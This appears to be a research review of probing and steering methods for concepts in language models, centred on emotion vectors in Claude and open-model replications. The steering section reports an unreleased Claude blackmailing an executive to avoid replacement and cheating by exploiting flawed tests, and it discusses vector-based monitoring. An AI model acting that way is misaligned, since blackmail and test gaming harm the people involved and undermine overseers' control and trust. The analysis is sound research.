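Redefinition may also help when people disagree about what a concept means. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compared the distances between sentence representations in two language models. The average distance between hate speech and other tweets was only 1.012 times the average distance within each group. For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in one model and 1.49 in the other. Since even trained annotators disagree about hate speech, narrower concepts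 such as "threatens a group" might be easier to test.

The models could still have a direction for hate speech despite the low ratio. Suppose two groups have equal spread in 2,880 independent dimensions, and their averages differ by four standard deviations in just one of them. Euclidean distances between the groups would be only about 0.1% larger than distances within them, but a linear probe could classify about 98% of examples correctly. Researchers should therefore test a probe before redefining the concept.

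Sometimes neither separating nor redefining the concepts works. In chess, for example, the rules can make it impossible to change a threat to the queen without changing something else. A researcher can then report a joint subspace, the set of all combinations of the entangled directions. For red and triangle, this would be the plane that contains both vectors. The researcher can erase the whole plane to test whether the network uses anything in it, without deciding which concept the overlap belongs to.

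A report of entangled concepts should include the cosine between their directions and a table of how steering along each direction changes every concept. Entangled directions support a weaker claim than separate ones would. If a network was shown only red triangles, we can claim only that it represents "red triangle" until someone tests it on red squares and blue triangles.

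## Language models: places, truth, user traits and emotions

Researchers have claimed that language models represent the location of places, the truth of statements, the traits of their users and the emotions in a text. The first three claims are about models whose activations anyone can record. Garg later compared the published probes for these claims with baselines computed from the text alone. Anthropic made the fourth claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose activations outsiders cannot record.

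### Places

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that the Llama-2 models represent the coordinates of named places. They gave the models place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. A name doesn't contain coordinates, so a good prediction seems to require knowledge of geography.

But a place's spelling can suggest its location. A town whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe, and one whose name ends in "-abad" is probably in Iran, Pakistan or India. Garg counted the runs of two to four characters in each name and predicted the coordinates from these counts. The predictions had an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between these scores and a perfect R² of 1. For a world map, 77% would mean an R² of 0.61 + 0.77 × 0.39 =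 0.91. The models therefore contain geographical information that spelling doesn't provide, as premise 3 requires.

Premise 4 is less certain. If a model stored only the country of each place, a probe could still predict that country's average coordinates, and its R² would be 0.90 if 90% of the variation in location is between countries. Including the country in the floor would show how much more the model contains about location.

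New York City allows a small version of that test, because every place in it has the same country and state. Garg's floor for the city is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The names give some clues to location, because they often include a borough or a number, and in much of Manhattan a higher street number means a place further north. The published probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter one. Neither clearly beat the floor, so these scores are not evidence that Llama-2 has a map of the city. Newer models may well have one, but probes on them would have to beat the same floor to show it.

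### Truth

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of a statement along a direction. Each of their datasets contains simple statements about one topic, such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means in English. Some datasets contain negated versions of the statements in another. The main evidence comes from transfer tests, which measure how well a probe trained on some datasets classifies the statements in a different one as true or false.

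Garg computed a baseline score using only short sequences of characters and words. The baseline was near chance within most datasets, but it reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the two number datasets. If all the numbers are between 50 and 100, for example, a statement that ends with "is larger than ninety-eight" is almost always false. A high score from a probe trained and tested on the number datasets is therefore little evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording.

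Testing on a different topic removes this shortcut, because number words don't help with Spanish vocabulary. When Garg trained the text-only model on the two number datasets and tested it on the translations, it scored 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same test, which is 94% of the way from the text-only model's score to a perfect score. When both were trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated translations, the text-only model scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

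The second test also guards against probes that detect only whether the city is in the country. A match makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false, so if the training data contain equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, detecting matches doesn't help a probe separate true statements from false ones. The probes must be detecting something closer to truth. This supports premises 1 to 3 well and premise 4 partially.

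But in 2026 experiments, Poulis and Lampinen and their colleagues showed that a truth direction can fail when the prompt changes or the model plays a role. Success across several lists of facts therefore doesn't guarantee success in an unfamiliar kind of conversation.

A "truth" direction can at best track what the model treats as true, because a model can't represent the truth about facts it never learned. In lists of simple facts, what the model treats as true usually matches what most people would say and what a sincere speaker believes. To separate these properties, researchers could use common misconceptions, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", stated by speakers who believe them and by speakers who are lying. A probe for what the model treats as true should give the same reading for both speakers, whereas a probe for sincerity should give different readings.

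### User traits

Chen and others reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat, the version of Llama-2 trained for conversation, can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their reading probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained a text classifier on the same conversations, and it scored 0.92 to 0.98. Every reading probe's score was within the classifier's 95% confidence interval. Chen and others' steering probes scored below the classifier.

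The reason is that the conversations were role-played, and the simulated user wrote in a way that revealed the trait. If a user mentions her grandchildren and her pension, a reader can guess her age without the model's activations. Garg found an equally high floor using the user's messages alone.

The probe scores therefore satisfy premise 1 but don't settle premise 3, because they would be about the same whether the model had inferred a profile of the user or only kept a record of the words. Garg's floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when the classifier was trained on conversations from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and tested on conversations from Llama-2-Chat. A probe that still scored 0.97 after the same change would be much better evidence that the model had inferred a profile.

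### How Anthropic found its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with a list of 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They computed one vector for each:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which a character experiences the emotion but the text doesn't name it. There were 205,200 stories, with the same topics for every emotion.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged over each story from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) onwards, when the emotion should be clear.
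3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.
4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed these directions from every vector.

Suppose there are only two activations, and they average (5, 3) over the stories about fear and (2, 2) over all the stories. The difference is (3, 1). If the neutral dialogues vary mainly along (0, 1), the last step removes that direction and leaves (3, 0) as the vector for "afraid".

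Using the same topics for every emotion is a good precaution because it keeps topic from distinguishing the emotions. But the events in the stories still vary with the emotion. A frightened character usually faces a threat, so the vector for "afraid" may partly represent danger.

To validate the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues checked a large collection of documents and found that each vector was most active on passages related to its emotion. They also used prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector less active.

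The Tylenol test is stronger than the first one because emotional words can't explain the change. But a vector that only responded to large numbers would behave the same way, so such a test should also include quantities for which a larger number is reassuring, such as the months of savings someone has left.

The researchers then compared the vectors with Claude's choices between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with those vectors while Claude read an option also made it choose that option more often.

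### Steering Claude towards desperation

The best-known experiment places Claude in a fictional company as an email assistant. Claude learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. Anthropic never released that version, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

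Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude programming tasks whose requirements it could meet only by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Steering with "desperate" increased this cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

Premise 5 requires more than a change in behaviour, and some details suggest that the effects depend on the emotion. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made Claude reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant, but their vectors had opposite effects, so a single direction for unpleasantness can't explain all the results.

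It is less clear that "desperate" is the right name. The vector could represent urgency, or the idea of having no acceptable options left, and either could make blackmail more likely. In some of the programming tasks, steering with "desperate" increased cheating while Claude's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Sofroniew and colleagues think this suggests that an emotion vector can affect behaviour without showing in the text. The result would also fit a vector that represents something less emotional than its name suggests. Steering with vectors for urgency and for a lack of options, at the same strength, would help to decide between these explanations.

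Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations. They don't claim that Claude feels anything or that the vectors track a lasting mood. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so while Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions.

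This complicates the paper's proposal to monitor the vectors for early signs of bad behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active when Claude read another person's desperate emails, and only later when it reasoned about its own options. A monitor that reacted to every spike would also flag models that were only reading an upsetting email.

### The same vectors in open models

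Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories for the replication.

Hollowell tested the claim that the vectors are arranged as psychologists arrange human emotions. In Claude, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most corresponds to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The next corresponds to arousal, which is high for rage and low for serenity. Both studies measured the match using people's ratings of 45 of the emotions.

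| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma's word vectors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation along the first direction | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, even though the arousal figures are almost the same. The match appears only in later layers and only with the full list of emotions. With random selections of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

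The last column is a baseline that Hollowell computed from the fixed vectors Gemma assigns to tokens before its first layer, so it reflects only which words the stories contain. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in this baseline, compared with 0.99 in the later layer. Much of the arrangement therefore comes from Claude's choice of words, although Gemma's layers strengthen the match with valence and produce most of the match with arousal.

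van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested how much the stories matter. Two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both sets through both models. The best correlations with valence were 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma. For arousal, both models exceeded 0.40 with Gemma's stories, but neither exceeded 0.21 with those from Apertus. Failing to find arousal in a model may thus say more about the stories than about the model.

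The match with valence also depended on the layer. Apertus showed almost no match in the first half of its layers, while in Gemma the match was strongest before the middle and then fell sharply. A researcher who copied Anthropic's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model could have missed the match in Gemma.

### Words and scenes that accompany an emotion

Emotion probes need to be compared with a text-only baseline as much as probes for user traits do. In *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026), a linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B classified descriptions of situations into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, but a classifier based on word counts scored 54.6%. One description labeled "furious", for instance, contains the word "pissed".

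If the ceiling were 100%, the probe would have closed (63.6 − 54.6) / (100 − 54.6), or about 20%, of the gap between 54.6% and the ceiling. That is probably too low, because nobody could reach 100% on this task. The labels distinguish "afraid" from "terrified", and "Passing of my mother" is labeled "devastated" but not "sad". Still, most of the probe's improvement over guessing comes from the words.

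*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) tests whether a valence direction instead merely reflects the structure of the stories used to find it. The study replaced the content words in nine emotion stories with invented ones and kept the grammar. The original direction ranked a positive film review above a negative one more than 83% of the time, compared with about 52% for the direction from the altered stories. This rules out sentence structure as the explanation, but it doesn't separate emotion from vocabulary, because replacing the words removes both.

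A direction can also track the scene in which an emotion usually occurs. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features that responded most strongly to texts about particular emotions. The feature for excitement promoted words such as "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the one for confusion promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Both features would pass a test of premise 1 but fail a test of premise 4.

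In the same study, steering with a randomly chosen feature produced incoherent text, and language models acting as judges labelled its emotion as "confusion" in six of seven judgments. Without this random control, the study might have listed the feature as one for confusion.

Hollowell also examined where Gemma's emotion vectors peak in ordinary documents. 52.6% of the peaks fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66.0% for random directions, so the emotion vectors did only a little better than chance. The emotion's own name appeared in 148 of the documents with the highest activations, but the peak fell on that name in only nine. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

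Hollowell concludes that the vectors usually activate on emotional passages but often peak on the wrong token within them. Showing the most strongly activating text, as Anthropic did, can therefore help form a hypothesis about a vector but is a weak test of it.

### Do open models use their emotion directions?

Neither replication tested steering, but in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) intervened on two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used labelled comments to find directions for eight emotions, then tested whether the models use these directions to classify tweets as positive or negative. A probe given only each tweet's readings along the eight directions classified 88.7% of tweets correctly on the smaller model and 90.7% on the larger.

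They then removed everything along these directions from one layer's activations and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. The random control in amnesic probing matched only the number of directions removed, but activations can be much larger along some directions than others. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion information from each text's activations, choosing the amount so that the total change was as close as possible to that in the random control.

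Removing the emotion directions reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones did, and the larger model's by 1.10 points more. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, which were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models thus seem to use information along these directions when they classify tweets, but they rely on it far less than one might expect from the probe's 90%. They may have the same information in other directions, or later layers may restore it. Khan and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

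How the vector was computed mattered here as well. Steering from negative towards positive emotions affected the models' answers less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After a cleanup with neutral texts, similar to Anthropic's, it affected them more. An attempt to repeat Anthropic's steering could therefore fail just because it skipped this step.

A pilot experiment in *Under Pressure* (2026) is closer to Anthropic's. In a model with 2 billion parameters, steering with a vector for pressure raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering with a vector for calm lowered it to 44.8%. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, both effects reversed. The experiment used only four prompts, so it provides very little evidence either way. The vectors for "urgency" and "approval" had a cosine similarity of 0.957, which illustrates how hard it can be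 to tell which concept a steering vector represents.

### Asking a model how it feels

When people outside a company cannot record a model's activations, they may ask the model instead. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether models' numerical answers agree with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

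Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. The rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 8 would give a rating of 7.4.

They read the probe twice, once over the model's last response before the question and once at the start of its answer. When the reading before the question was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the concept. For the reading at the start of the answer, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. Over a conversation, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus tended to rise while the probe readings fell.

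The ratings were not specific either. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, and picking a probe at random would give 8. A finer measure did find a slightly closer relation to the right probe. The models' ratings of themselves were related almost as strongly to their ratings of how the user seemed as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings didn't match the right probe any better.

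Steering along the probed directions moved the ratings the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings depend on those directions to some extent. This doesn't show that the ratings measure the state that existed before anyone asked for them.

Martorell and Bianchi argue that asking the model for a rating changes its state. Probe readings at the start of the answer typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from those at the start of an ordinary reply. However, a question about the length of the previous response caused an equally large shift. It is at least as plausible that the probes, which the researchers fitted on full responses, react to the model being about to write a single digit. Under either explanation, the rating is a poor guide to what the probes measured before the question.

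According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic compared its models' numerical reports of sentiment with readings from emotion probes in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The correlations were moderate at best, and Anthropic read the probes only after the question. Outsiders therefore can't use a model's answers in place of its activations.

### What outsiders can check

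Outsiders can partly check the texts behind Anthropic's claim. Anthropic didn't release its stories or code, but it published the list of emotions and the story prompt, so anyone with access to Claude can generate similar stories. Hollowell read 300 newly generated stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. Anyone could also train a classifier on such stories to test how well word counts alone predict the emotion.

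They can also try the method on open models, but a result that differs from Anthropic's is hard to interpret. The difference could come from the model, the stories or a step that Anthropic didn't describe fully, such as the exact layer. Hollowell cites a 2026 study by Jeong in which such choices could reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03. A matching result would show that the method works on other models, which makes the claim about Claude more plausible but doesn't test it.

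The steering results are the hardest to check. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare the "desperate" vector with random vectors in Claude, try another layer, or edit the emails to see what the vector responds to. Outsiders also can't reproduce the 22% blackmail rate measured without steering, because it comes from an unreleased version of Claude. Premise 5, which makes the claim important, therefore rests for now on Anthropic's own account.

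A company could allow much better checks without releasing its model. Outside researchers could submit texts and receive only the readings along the published vectors, which would be enough to compute floors and test nuisance edits. To check premise 5, they could specify in advance the vectors (including random and closely related ones), strengths and prompts, and the company could run the model and return the outputs.
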